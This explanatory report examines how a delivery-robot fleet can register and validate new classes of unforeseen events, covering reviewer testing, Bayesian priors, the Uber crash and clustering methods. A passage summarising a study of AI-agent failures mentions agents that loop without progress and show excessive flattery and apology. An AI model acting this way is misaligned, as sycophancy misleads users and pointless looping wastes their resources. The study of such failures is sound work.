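The company can measure how often reviewers miss new events by planting cases whose answers it already knows. Airport security does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Measuring a miss rate near 30% to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 80 planted cases, or two a day for 40 days. The planted cases should look like ordinary flags, and the reviewers' answers to them must never reach a real robot.

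Planted cases can also improve detection, but only of things like those planted. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, volunteers searched for two rare letters, T and O. When every planted case contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Planting sheep may therefore help reviewers recognize goats but not a sinkhole. Once reviewers have seen a planted class, it also no longer tests how they handle something new, so the company needs to keep planting different ones.

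Telling reviewers the correct answer after every case may backfire. Caruso and colleagues found that immediate feedback was associated with a larger shift toward answering "not there", probably because it repeatedly reminds reviewers that targets are rare. Weekly summaries may be safer, but the evidence on delayed feedback comes from a single publication.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

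Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice unexpected behavior, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions.

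These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them that year. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 14 does not apply directly to robotaxis, because road vehicles have their own approval rules.

The article sets no maximum error rate for overseers. A regulator would have to decide whether reviewers who miss 30% of new events provide effective oversight.

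### Experts who label flight anomalies

Airlines usually look for dangerous flying by checking flight recordings against fixed limits, which cannot reveal kinds of problems nobody has set a limit for. *Novel Active Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection in Aviation*, by Memarzadeh, Matthews and colleagues, describes SALAD, a system from NASA's Ames Research Center and partner organizations. SALAD learns from a few recordings that experts have labeled and many that they have not, then selects more for them to review.

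Memarzadeh and colleagues used 30,522 recordings of aircraft approaching to land, each covering 160 seconds and 19 measurements. About two thirds were normal. The others had an abnormal speed, an abnormal descent path or late extension of the wing flaps. They report reliable performance with labels for only 1% of the data, and say that the system can identify unknown anomalies. All three anomalies are standard signs of an unstable approach, so even an anomaly that was new to the model was already familiar in aviation.

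One way of selecting recordings is to choose those with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the classifier is:

H = −[p(1) × log p(1) + … + p(K) × log p(K)]

The sheep that the robot mistook for a dog with 97.6% confidence would have an entropy of 0.13, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes, so they would be near the bottom of the experts' list. The researchers also tested random selection, a method based on disagreement within the model, and their own method based on clusters of similar recordings. A fleet that selects cases by uncertainty should add some at random, so that reviewers sometimes see events that the classifier got wrong with high confidence.

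Memarzadeh and colleagues note that experts may disagree about the same event. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this when most cases are ordinary. If two of the fleet's reviewers each called 91% of flags "known" at random, they would agree 84% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for such chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Reviewers who agreed on 90% of cases could have a kappa of only about 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If reviewers repeatedly disagree about one kind of event, the list of classes may lack one for it.

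An unusual flight may be harmless, so the experts have to judge whether an anomaly matters as well as what it is. They work from recordings after the aircraft has landed, so no robot is held up while they decide. If they find an anomaly that fits none of the existing classes, they can add a class, and the next round of training includes it.

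## Registering a new class that assumes almost nothing

When a reviewer answers "none of these" for the flock of sheep, the company has to store that answer, or the next reviewer will spend another 15 minutes on the same question. Registration stores it by adding a provisional class to the list. The company has seen livestock only once, but it must still decide what every robot is allowed to do when it encounters livestock again.

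### What a registration record holds

A record for the sheep might look like this:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Triggering events | One flock of about thirty sheep, with the video, time, place and reviewer's answer |
| Description | A group of four-legged animals, 0.5 to 2 meters tall, moving together |
| Prior on outcomes | Chance that ordinary handling goes wrong: Beta(1,1), explained below |
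| Permitted actions | Stop or back away; edge past only while a reviewer watches |
| Owner | A named engineer |
| Expiry date | 90 days after registration |

The video matters more than the name because an engineer may later want to redefine the class, perhaps to cover any group of animals, and will need the original evidence. If the expiry date passes without a decision, the robots should go back to flagging sheep and stopping. If they went back to the rule for dogs, they would edge past sheep without the owner having decided that this was safe.

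The prior in the record covers only what happens when a robot meets livestock. The rate at which new classes appear is a separate estimate.

The description has to be loose, because one flock doesn't show what the next will look like, but a very loose description makes the class harder to recognize. In the early 1990s, *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems* added an "unknown" state to a fault detector for the antennas that NASA uses to communicate with spacecraft. The paper assumed that an unknown fault could produce any combination of measurements within set limits, all equally likely. If engineers double the range of each of two measurements, the probability density of the unknown state falls to a quarter, so an observation must be four times less likely under the known states before the detector assigns it to the unknown one. If they double the ranges of twelve measurements,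 the factor is 4,096.

Smyth calls choosing such a distribution "basically ill-posed", but the detector worked in a test on an antenna in California. It assigned some odd behavior to the unknown state, and a later inspection found real disturbances of unknown origin in the sensor data. A version without the unknown state had attributed them to a known fault.

### Starting from a uniform prior

Let p be the chance that something goes wrong when a robot edges past livestock. With the fleet's costs, edging past is worthwhile only if p is below 0.8%. A *uniform* prior makes every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. It belongs to the family of Beta(a, b) distributions, whose density is proportional to

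p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The uniform prior is Beta(1,1). Each harmful occurrence adds 1 to a, and each harmless one adds 1 to b. After n harmless occurrences and no harmful ones, the distribution is Beta(1, n + 1), which gives

P(p < 0.8%) = 1 − 0.992^(n + 1)

This first reaches 95% when n is 372. A single accident along the way would raise the requirement to about 590 occurrences.

A reviewer has to supervise these occurrences, because a robot that always stops collects no evidence about edging past. At 15 minutes each, 372 occurrences take 93 hours of review. The company could finish in 19 days for rental scooters, at 20 occurrences a day, but would need more than seven years for livestock, at one flock a week with each flock counted as one occurrence.

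If the company cared only about expected loss, it could stop supervising much sooner. The mean of Beta(1, n + 1) is 1/(n + 2), which falls below 0.8% after 124 harmless occurrences. At that point, the probability that the true risk is below 0.8% is only 63%. The 95% standard is a reasonable safety margin, since a wrong release would affect every later encounter.

Restricting the action helps more than relaxing the standard. Suppose a robot that passes at a crawl does only 50 units of damage when something goes wrong. The break-even risk is then 4/50, or 8%, and 35 harmless occurrences are enough for 95% confidence that the actual risk is lower. The record could therefore permit crawling past long before ordinary handling.

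### How the choice of prior changes the answer

Beta(1,1) is a strong assumption. Its average is 50%, so before seeing any evidence, the company expects half of all encounters with sheep to go wrong.

The uniform prior also depends on which quantity the engineers choose. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) gives the simplest version of the problem: a prior uniform in a quantity S is not uniform in S². Suppose the fleet's robots meet livestock once a day, and the engineers put a uniform prior on the chance of at least one accident in a year. This is equivalent to a Beta(1,365) prior on the risk per encounter, though it sounds just as neutral as a uniform one. The company would be almost 95% sure that edging past is safe before it had seen a single flock, and eight harmless encounters would take it past 95%.

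In 1946 the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that avoids this:

prior(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

Here θ is the unknown quantity and I(θ) is the *Fisher information*, which measures how well the data can distinguish θ from nearby values. If ψ is another way to express the same quantity, then I(θ) = I(ψ) × (dψ/dθ)². *Variational Bayes Inference in Digital Receivers* (2018) explains that the square root of I(θ) therefore converts in the same way as a probability density. So engineers get the same answer whether they work with risk per encounter or per year.

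For outcomes that are either harmful or harmless, the Jeffreys prior is Beta(½,½). It puts more probability near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does and requires about 240 harmless occurrences.

The *maximum-entropy* approach, developed by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, picks the most spread-out distribution consistent with what the engineers think they know. If they know only that p lies between 0 and 1, the result is the uniform prior again. If they also think the average risk is 1%, the result is a curve that falls off roughly as e^(−100p), and the requirement is about 270, a figure only as reliable as the source of the 1% estimate.

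| Prior | Initial probability that the risk is below 0.8% | Harmless occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, risk per encounter | 0.8% | 372 |
| Jeffreys | 5.7% | About 240 |
| Maximum entropy, average of 1% | 55% | About 270 |
| Uniform, risk per year | 94.7% | 8 |

*The effect of prior probabilities on quantification and propagation of imprecise probabilities* (2017) points out that a prior can look vaguer than the uniform one but contain more information. For example, an engineer who wants to leave the risk of an accident open might put a very wide bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10, on its log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. This gives a 63% probability that the risk is either below 0.8% or above 99.2%, and only 37% that it is anywhere in between.

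A uniform prior on a curve's parameter can also favor some shapes over others. In an example from *Functional Uniform Priors for Nonlinear Modelling* (2011), a uniform prior on a single parameter between 0 and 5 puts most of its probability on curves that drop quickly toward zero. The paper proposes spreading the probability evenly over the shapes of the curves instead. If a robot used such a curve to describe how a flock's alarm falls with distance, a uniform prior on the parameter would amount to assuming that sheep notice the robot only when it is very close.

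### Whether any prior can represent ignorance

Some Bayesians object that the Jeffreys prior depends on the experiment, according to *Modification of Bayesian Updating where Continuous Parameters have Differing Relationships* (2013). If the company plans a fixed number of supervised encounters, the prior is Beta(½,½). If it plans to continue until the first accident, the prior is proportional to 1/[p√(1 − p)], even though the sheep behave the same way under either plan. The area under this second curve is infinite and stays infinite after any number of harmless encounters, so the engineers could not calculate a probability from it until an accident happened.

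When there are several unknowns, such as the risk of injury and the length of the delay, statisticians often prefer *reference priors*, which maximize the information the data are expected to add. The resulting prior can depend on which unknown the engineers rank first. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) accepts reference priors as a fallback convention, provided that nobody takes them to represent ignorance.

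José Bernardo, who introduced reference priors, agrees. He and Adrian Smith write, "There is no 'objective' prior that represents ignorance", in a passage quoted in *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors* (2014). Critics draw different conclusions from this. *Is non-informative Bayesian analysis appropriate for wildlife management* (2015) suggests that an expert's openly subjective prior may be better, because others can see the judgment and challenge it. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* still favors uniform priors, as long as analysts apply them to quantities in a simple, sensible form.

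*Rejoinder* (2009) calls the debate "endless, hopeless and possibly fruitless" and recommends measuring how much the prior affects the result, which is the most useful advice for a registration record. The first three priors in the table require between 240 and 372 occurrences, so whichever of these the company picks, it will have to supervise a rare class for months or years. The second column clearly shows that the fourth prior nearly assumes the conclusion.

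I would not choose among them by asking which is least informative, because none wins that contest.

Beta(1,1) on the risk per encounter is a sensible default because it is the slowest of the four priors to release the robot. If it is wrong, the usual result is an unnecessary stop (4 units) rather than an accident (500 units).

### Borrowing from similar classes

Seven years of supervision for sheep seems excessive when the fleet has met thousands of dogs. A *hierarchical* prior uses that experience by treating each class's risk as a draw from a common distribution, which engineers estimate from the known classes. Suppose ordinary handling goes wrong in about one in 250 encounters with known animals, and the engineers summarize this as Beta(1,249). This prior has the same effect as having already seen 248 flocks pass safely, so the requirement for sheep drops from 372 harmless occurrences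 to 124.

Borrowing from the old classes is justified only if the new class could as easily have been one of them. That is doubtful for the sheep. The known animals have a low risk partly because engineers spent years adjusting the rules for them, and the sheep were registered as a new class because they did not fit the old ones.

The error can be expensive. Under Beta(1,249), the expected risk is 0.4%, so a company that went by expected loss would let its robots edge past sheep immediately. If the true risk is 5%, the first accident raises the estimate only to 2/251, still just below 0.8%, so the robots carry on. They stop only after a second accident, which takes about 40 encounters on average. By then the company has lost 1,000 units, compared with 160 if the robots had stopped every time.

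Designers of clinical trials face the same problem when they borrow results from earlier patients. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (January 2026), covers borrowing from earlier trials and between groups of patients. Companies must justify how they use the earlier data and show that it will not bias the results, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) lists safeguards for borrowing among the agency's core expectations.

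Trial statisticians use mixtures as a safeguard. The engineers could do the same, giving half the weight to Beta(1,249) and half to Beta(1,1). If the first encounter with sheep ends in an accident, the weight on the borrowed half falls from 50% to below 1%, because accidents are so improbable under it. If sheep turn out to be as harmless as dogs, the company needs 133 occurrences instead of 124, which is a small increase for that protection.

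After a few dozen registrations, the register will be a better source to borrow from. The company will then know how often ordinary handling went wrong for classes that were new at the time, and those classes are a much closer comparison for sheep than dogs are.

### An outbreak detector with a place for unknown diseases

Shen and Cooper (2009), in *Bayesian Modeling of Unknown Diseases for Biosurveillance*, tested whether a class with a uniform prior is useful alongside well-described ones. Their program looks for disease outbreaks in the symptoms of patients who visited emergency departments in the past 24 hours. For each known disease, it has an informative Beta prior on the share of patients with a symptom such as cough. They estimated the prior for ordinary patients from a year of hospital records in Pittsburgh and took those for outbreak diseases from expert assessments. For an unknown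 disease, they used Beta(1,1), which makes every share of coughing patients equally likely.

In a small example, ten patients have the same disease, and the program must decide whether it is a known one that makes 90% of patients cough or an unknown one with a uniform prior on its cough rate. Under the uniform prior, every count from 0 to 10 coughing patients has a probability of 1/11, or about 9%. If nine patients cough, the known disease is clearly the better explanation, because it gives that count a probability of 39%. If only five cough, the known disease gives that count a probability of 0.15%, and the unknown disease explains it about 60 times as well. A uniform prior never fits the data very well, so the unknown disease is the better explanation only when the specific models fit badly.

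The program combines the diseases into one likelihood ratio comparing an outbreak with no outbreak and raises an alert when the ratio passes a threshold.

Shen and Cooper simulated outbreaks of three diseases (cryptosporidiosis, early-stage anthrax and inhalation tularemia) on top of background cases based on a hospital with about 130 emergency patients a day. They used three symptoms, three levels of severity and 96 starting dates, which gave 2,592 data sets. To make a disease "unknown", they left it out of the program and included a different one. They set every threshold to allow one false alert a month.

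| Average time to detect the outbreak | Without an unknown class | With an unknown class |
|---|---|---|
| The program has a model of the disease | 6.05 days | 6.18 days |
| The program has no model of the disease | 7.14 days | 6.38 days |

The extra class delayed detection of modeled diseases by about three hours and sped up detection of unmodeled ones by about 18 hours. Shen and Cooper calculate that the class shortens the average detection time if the probability that an outbreak comes from an unmodeled disease is above 0.14. This probability assumes an outbreak is already under way, so it is far higher than the chance that a new disease appears on a given day.

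The break-even point gives every hour of delay equal weight. If a day's delay does more harm with a new disease, because no treatment or vaccine is ready, the extra class is worth adding even when a new disease is less likely. However, the outbreaks were simulated, the program received one symptom at a time, and its "unknown" diseases were ones doctors know well.

The researchers were also studying semi-informative priors, which might assume only that an outbreak makes a symptom more common than usual. This weak assumption stops the program from assigning probability to outbreaks that make people cough less. A later paper by Aronis, Ferraro and colleagues, *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled* (2020), describes a model that can also characterize an unmodeled disease from patient-care reports, and evaluates it on historical data.

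### The "other" label in the Uber crash

A catch-all class can also do harm if its default settings contain an assumption that nobody examined. On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The final report by the NTSB lists how the software labeled her and where it expected her to go:

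| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
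| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted movement from an object's past positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Objects labeled "other" had no goal. The software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also discarded an object's past positions whenever the label changed, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was moving, even though she walked steadily across the road for more than four seconds.

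Uber's software gave any object labeled "other" a 100% probability of staying where it was, so even the catch-all class carried a strong assumption. None of the known classes fitted a jaywalking pedestrian either, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the design did not consider such pedestrians.

Other decisions contributed to the death. The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second because the company was worried about false alarms. It was also not designed to brake hard if that would only soften a collision. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

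Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. In a simulation by the company, the newer version recognized the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. That version included several other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much keeping the past positions helped.

Cruise's software, which treated unclassified objects as people, also relied on a strong assumption, but one that erred toward caution.

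A delivery robot could assume that an unknown object may move in any direction at up to 3 meters per second. After two seconds, the object could be anywhere within 6 meters of its last known position, so on this assumption alone the robot would stop for every plastic bag. A few measured positions narrow the range, provided that the software keeps them regardless of the object's label. Engineers who register a class should also check how the software handles each entry they leave blank, because it may turn a blank for "expected movement" into a zero.

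### How people and language models propose new classes

Someone has to notice that a class is missing before anyone can register it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Babysitting AI Agents*, where they drew on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities to classify how AI agents depart from what users expect.

The researchers first sorted 120 posts about such failures by hand and drew up a list of categories. They then gave a language model the list, with definitions and examples, and asked it to find failures that the list did not cover. The model had to use an existing category if one fit reasonably well, even if its name or description was imperfect. Each proposal for a new category had to include a reusable one-sentence definition, an exact quote from the post, a confidence score and an explanation of why the existing categories did not fit.

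The team ran this on increasingly large samples, such as 1%, 5% and 10% of the posts, and a researcher reviewed every proposal. They stopped when a round produced no new categories. The process added six categories, for a total of 23.

These requirements would suit a fleet's register too, because a reviewer can check an excerpt and a definition much faster than a bare name. The final definitions also state what a category excludes. For example, an agent that keeps running without progress belongs in a different category from one that makes progress at excessive cost.

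To sort the full collection, Mittal and colleagues used a separate prompt that prohibited new categories. If no category fitted perfectly, the model had to choose the closest one with lower confidence, or report no failure if none was a reasonable fit. This keeps the counts consistent, but a system that ran only this prompt would put new kinds of failure in existing categories. A company also needs to keep running the prompt that allows new categories.

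The list may be incomplete even after a round with no new proposals. The sorting model found failures in 4,367 posts, so a 10% sample would contain roughly 440 of them. A sample of that size would have about a 64% chance of missing a category that appears in one in 1,000 of these posts. The posts also came mostly from people who use agents for programming.

People leave out many failures when asked to list them from memory. When 73 experienced users were asked to describe a time an agent had let them down, their answers covered only 14 of the 23 categories. After they read short scenarios, each of the 23 was familiar to at least one participant from experience. Thirteen of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery and apology had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Designers who brainstorm a list of event classes probably also leave out familiar things, so they should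 look through recordings as well.

Different groups may register the same thing under different names. For example, researchers have used "infinite agentic loop", "semantic livelock" and "agent loops" to describe agents that keep running without making progress. Searching a register by description before adding to it would prevent some duplicates.

### Registers for harms nobody foresaw

A single company's register contains only events its own systems have encountered. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) proposes a government-run register of harmful events involving AI, modeled on systems for drugs, aviation and cybersecurity. The paper points out that two of the FDA's reporting systems let the agency monitor risks without specifying them in advance. One of them receives reports ranging from bad drug reactions to confusing labels.

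A register can cover unforeseen events if it defines reportable events by their consequences. "Any event that causes a death" includes kinds of accident that nobody has imagined, unlike "any collision with a pedestrian". The FDA also records whether an event was unexpected, meaning nobody had observed or documented it before. A register for AI could use the same entry to identify candidates for new classes.

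Gailmard and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow set of severe events that developers must report, while anyone may report milder ones voluntarily. If the criteria are too broad, important reports can get lost among minor ones. But a new kind of harm may begin with mild cases, which developers would not have to report. Voluntary reports may catch some of these, although Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary systems suffer from underreporting. They also propose reviewing the criteria regularly, possibly with expiry dates written into the law. California, for instance, has amended its data breach law several times to cover new types of sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers.

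People also have to recognize that something reportable has happened, which is hardest when that kind of harm has no name. And a register of harms doesn't count harmless events. Ten reports of agents paying the wrong bank suggest a much higher error rate if agents handled 100 such notices than if they handled 100,000. Gailmard and colleagues therefore call for data on how often people use the systems. The delivery company's calculation for sheep relies on 372 uneventful encounters, and nobody can do the same calculation for a national register without usage data.

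## Limiting the number and cost of false classes

A reviewer who answers "none of these" can be wrong. If the fleet's reviewers had the radiologists' 20% false alarm rate, they would call 28 of the week's 140 false flags new, about three times the number of truly new events they would recognize. If one such answer were enough to register a class, most newly registered classes would be false.

A *false registration* happens when engineers register a new class for events that already belong to a known one, such as dogs in the snow, or for events that have nothing relevant in common, such as a puddle and a street musician.

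### What a false class costs

If the company registers "pale four-legged animal" as a new class after the first snowfall, dogs in the snow will go to that class. The dog class then loses the unusual examples that would have improved it most, and the next dog in the snow fits it even worse. The new class also starts from a uniform prior, so the robots need 372 supervised encounters, or 93 hours of review, before they may edge past animals they had already passed safely many times.

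Similar categories also confuse human annotators and make an automatic classifier less effective, according to *A Robust Framework for Classifying Evolving Document Streams in an Expert-Machine-Crowd Setting* (2016).

A false class that causes five extra stops a day adds 20 units of loss and 75 minutes of review. Twenty-six such classes would add 32.5 hours of review a day and 520 units of loss, more than the fleet's total loss of 328 with the loose detector.

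Attackers can deliberately cause a system to register a new class. If three similar unusual events are enough to create one, a criminal could send a payment filter three strange payments that imitate a competitor's invoices, and the filter might then hold the competitor's real ones. A class whose rule lets payments through would help the criminal even more.

### Category proliferation in adaptive resonance theory

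Algorithms that open classes without a reviewer easily produce false ones. One long-established family is based on adaptive resonance theory (ART), Stephen Grossberg's theory of how brains learn new patterns without losing old ones. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch, 2019) describes the basic procedure. The algorithm finds the category that best fits an event and checks whether the match reaches a threshold called the *vigilance*. If it does, the algorithm adds the event to the category and adjusts the category to fit it. Otherwise the algorithm tries the next-best category, and if none passes, it opens a new one.

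In fuzzy ART, probably the most widely used version, an event I is a list of features between 0 and 1, followed by one minus each feature. Its match with a category's weights w is

match = [min(I(1), w(1)) + min(I(2), w(2)) + …] / [I(1) + I(2) + …]

For a category that contains only one event, the match is one minus the average difference between that event's features and the new event's. Suppose a robot measures height and speed, and its only category contains one dog, with height 0.4 and speed 0.5. A sheep with height 0.6 and speed 0.3 has a match of 0.8, and a dog in a wheeled harness with height 0.5 and speed 0.35 has a match of 0.875.

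With a vigilance of 0.75, the algorithm puts all three animals in one category, and with 0.95 it gives each its own. With 0.85, the result depends on the order in which they arrive. The dog in the harness joins the other dog if it arrives before the sheep, but if it arrives afterward, it joins the sheep, which it matches at 0.925.

Brito da Silva and colleagues list order dependence and the choice of vigilance as open problems. Engineers don't have to choose the number of clusters, but they do have to choose the vigilance, often by trial and error. High vigilance leads to *category proliferation*, with one category per event in the extreme case. Overlapping classes can also cause it.

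### Why a Dirichlet process mixture adds small clusters

A Dirichlet process mixture combines the Ewens rule for opening clusters with a model of what the events in each cluster look like. It needs no vigilance setting, so many scientists have used it to find out how many groups their data contain. Biologists, for example, have applied it to genetic samples from 216 impalas to estimate how many separate populations the animals came from, which can influence conservation policy.

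Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, proved that such a count can be wrong however much data there is. In their example, every observation comes from a single bell curve, and the model is given the curve's width but not its center. As observations accumulate, the probability the model assigns to "one cluster" goes to 0, when it should approach 1.

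The prior shows why. With θ = 1, the probability that n events form a single cluster is 1/n. The probability that one particular event stands alone and the rest form a cluster is only 1/[n(n − 1)], but there are n such splits, so their total probability is 1/(n − 1), slightly more than for a single cluster. The observations don't correct this, because on average they make such a split less likely by only a limited factor.

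The model can also split off two or more events. Splitting off k events has about 1/k times the prior probability of a single cluster. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the splits together eventually outweigh the correct answer.

*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extended the result to many other kinds of data and to mixtures based on the two-parameter rule. The estimate never settles on the true number of clusters in these models either. In a simulation with four true clusters, a typical result contained those four and a few tiny extra ones.

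This does not undermine the forecasts of how often new classes appear, because they were based on counts of classes that people had already labeled, whereas a mixture model has to infer the labels. Miller and Harrison attribute the problem to misuse of the model, which assumes infinitely many components but still estimates the overall distribution of the data well.

Many researchers ignore tiny clusters. The fleet can't do that, because a real new class also starts out tiny. For example, after the fleet has encountered one flock, the livestock cluster contains only one event.

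### Whether a better prior solves the problem

Miller and Harrison recommend putting a prior on the number of components. The estimated number then converges to the true number under general conditions, if the data come from a finite mixture of the assumed type.

*Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) keeps the Dirichlet process but puts a prior on θ, its concentration parameter. The paper proves that the estimated number of clusters then converges to the true number if each cluster covers a limited range and the clusters lie far enough apart. With a fixed θ, the estimate does not converge to the true number even under these conditions. A uniform prior on θ between 0 and a fixed limit is enough for convergence.

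Dogs and sheep are unlikely to be that well separated in the features extracted from camera images. The remedy works by pushing θ toward zero as data accumulate, so a model that had learned from years of dogs and strollers would be slower to create a new class for the first sheep.

Another option is to correct the result afterward. Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, show that the problem also affects several models with an upper limit on the number of clusters. They prove that an existing procedure, Merge-Truncate-Merge, finds the right number for some of these models by merging nearly identical clusters and folding very small ones into their neighbors. To set its cutoffs, engineers need to know how fast the model's estimates converge, which varies by model.

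In practice the extra clusters may be a modest problem. Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, simulated 50 datasets of 10,000 points from four clusters, the smallest with 1% of the points. The Dirichlet process mixture tended to find too many clusters, but two methods of summarizing its output gave exactly four for every dataset. The choice of method mattered, because another one produced 161 clusters from one of the datasets.

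The researchers then used a model that could not represent the tilted shape of one cluster. The model covered that cluster with several others, so even the most effective summary gave seven clusters in most cases, with or without a prior on the number of components. This result is the most relevant to the fleet because no simple curve describes all the ways a dog can look. *CliPS* (2026) still presents priors on the number of components and on the concentration parameter as alternatives, but neither corrects a wrong assumption about shape.

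### Waiting for several similar flags

A simple control is to wait for several similar flagged events before registering a new class. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) describes an early example, OLINDDA, which holds unknown events in a short-term queue and clusters them periodically. It then merges each cluster with a similar existing one or adds it as a new cluster.

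Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009), in *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints*, developed a method that can detect a new class before anyone has labeled its members. As *Integrating Novel Class Detection with Classification for Concept-Drifting Data Streams* (Masud and colleagues, 2009) explains, the new events must be close to one another and far from the training data. The method gives each unusual event the score

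(b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the event's average distance to its q nearest unusual neighbors, and b is its average distance to the q nearest examples of the closest known class. If a sheep is 2 units from other flagged sheep and 8 from the nearest dogs, its score is 0.75. The method declares a new class only when enough events have positive scores. The user has to set the threshold, as *Adaptive Image Stream Classification via Convolutional Neural Network with Intrinsic Similarity Metrics* (2018) points out.

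Researchers still compare new methods with this one, as in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026), which predicts that new classes will be harder to detect when they make up a small share of the data. Its extreme case is a 5% share, about forty times the fleet's 0.12%.

The table shows what happens if the system registers a class automatically after a given number of similar flags in a week, which helps in choosing that number. It assumes that the fleet's 140 weekly false flags fall randomly and evenly on 50 kinds of scene, an average of 2.8 each, and that the detector catches 80% of new events, as before.

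| Similar flags needed | False classes in the first week | Time to register scooters (20 a day) | Weekly chance of registering a class met once a day | Weekly chance of registering a class met once a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26.5 | 4.5 hours | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 7.5 hours | 66% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 1.2 | 10.5 hours | 33% | Almost zero |
| 10 | 0.03 | 15 hours | 6% | Almost zero |

Ten flags is the lowest threshold that brings the expected number of false classes below 0.05. For the scooters, waiting for ten flags instead of three takes ten and a half hours longer. If the robots could recognize scooters as soon as the class was registered, they would misread about two more during that delay, a loss of nearly 900 units.

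The wait is much longer for less common classes. A class that the fleet meets once a day would take about 17 weeks to register on average, and the robots would misread about 24 of its events in the meantime, at a cost of almost 12,000 units. Livestock would almost never qualify, because the fleet meets only one flock a week. Removing the one-week limit doesn't help, because an ordinary kind of scene collects ten false flags in less than four weeks.

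Ten flags may also be too few if the false flags are unevenly spread. If half of them came from five kinds of scene, such as mirrored shop windows, each kind would average 14 a week, and four or five of them would become false classes in the first week.

Requiring reviewers to agree is a better filter. If reviewers call 28 of the 140 false flags new, requiring three such answers for the same kind of scene creates about one false class in the first week, and requiring five creates about 0.01. However, reviewers who share a misconception may all misjudge the same scene in the same way. For rare and dangerous classes such as livestock, a person should be able to register the class after one event, and other controls should limit the damage if that person is wrong.

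### Controlling errors over a stream of tests

Statisticians treat each decision to register as a test of the claim that nothing new has appeared. With a 5% error rate per test, a system that keeps testing will eventually register something false. One solution is to divide a total error budget of 5% among all future tests, giving test number i the level

0.05 × 6 / (π² × i²)

These levels add up to 5% over an endless series of tests, so the chance of ever making a false registration is at most 5%. But the levels shrink quickly, from 3% for the first test to 0.12% for the fifth and 0.08% for the sixth. A conformal p-value computed from 999 known events cannot be below 0.1%. If the fleet tested every one of the 2,000 events it sees each day, it could not register anything after the fifth.

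Online *false discovery rate* methods have the looser goal of limiting the expected share of registrations that are false. A company that registers 20 classes at a 10% rate therefore accepts about two false ones on average. A rule called LOND multiplies each test's significance level by one plus the number of discoveries so far, so each discovery gives later tests a higher level than they would otherwise have. When discoveries are rare, the levels still shrink toward zero.

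*Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) presents rules designed for this situation. They can still detect anomalies when these are extremely rare and neighboring measurements depend on each other, two conditions that earlier rules had trouble with.

*Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (2020) compares several rules on seven months of New York taxi passenger counts. Within the periods labeled as anomalous, its method raised 201 alarms, compared with 178 for a rule called LORD++ and 137 for LOND. These totals exclude false alarms at other times. Each alarm marks a single moment, and the dataset has only five labeled anomalies, including Thanksgiving and a snowstorm, so a fleet that registered a class for every alarm would have about 200 classes for five events.

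*E-values* allow a different kind of test, which works like a bet against the claim that nothing new has appeared. A gambler starts with 1 unit and bets at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000, so engineers can check the wealth as often as they like.

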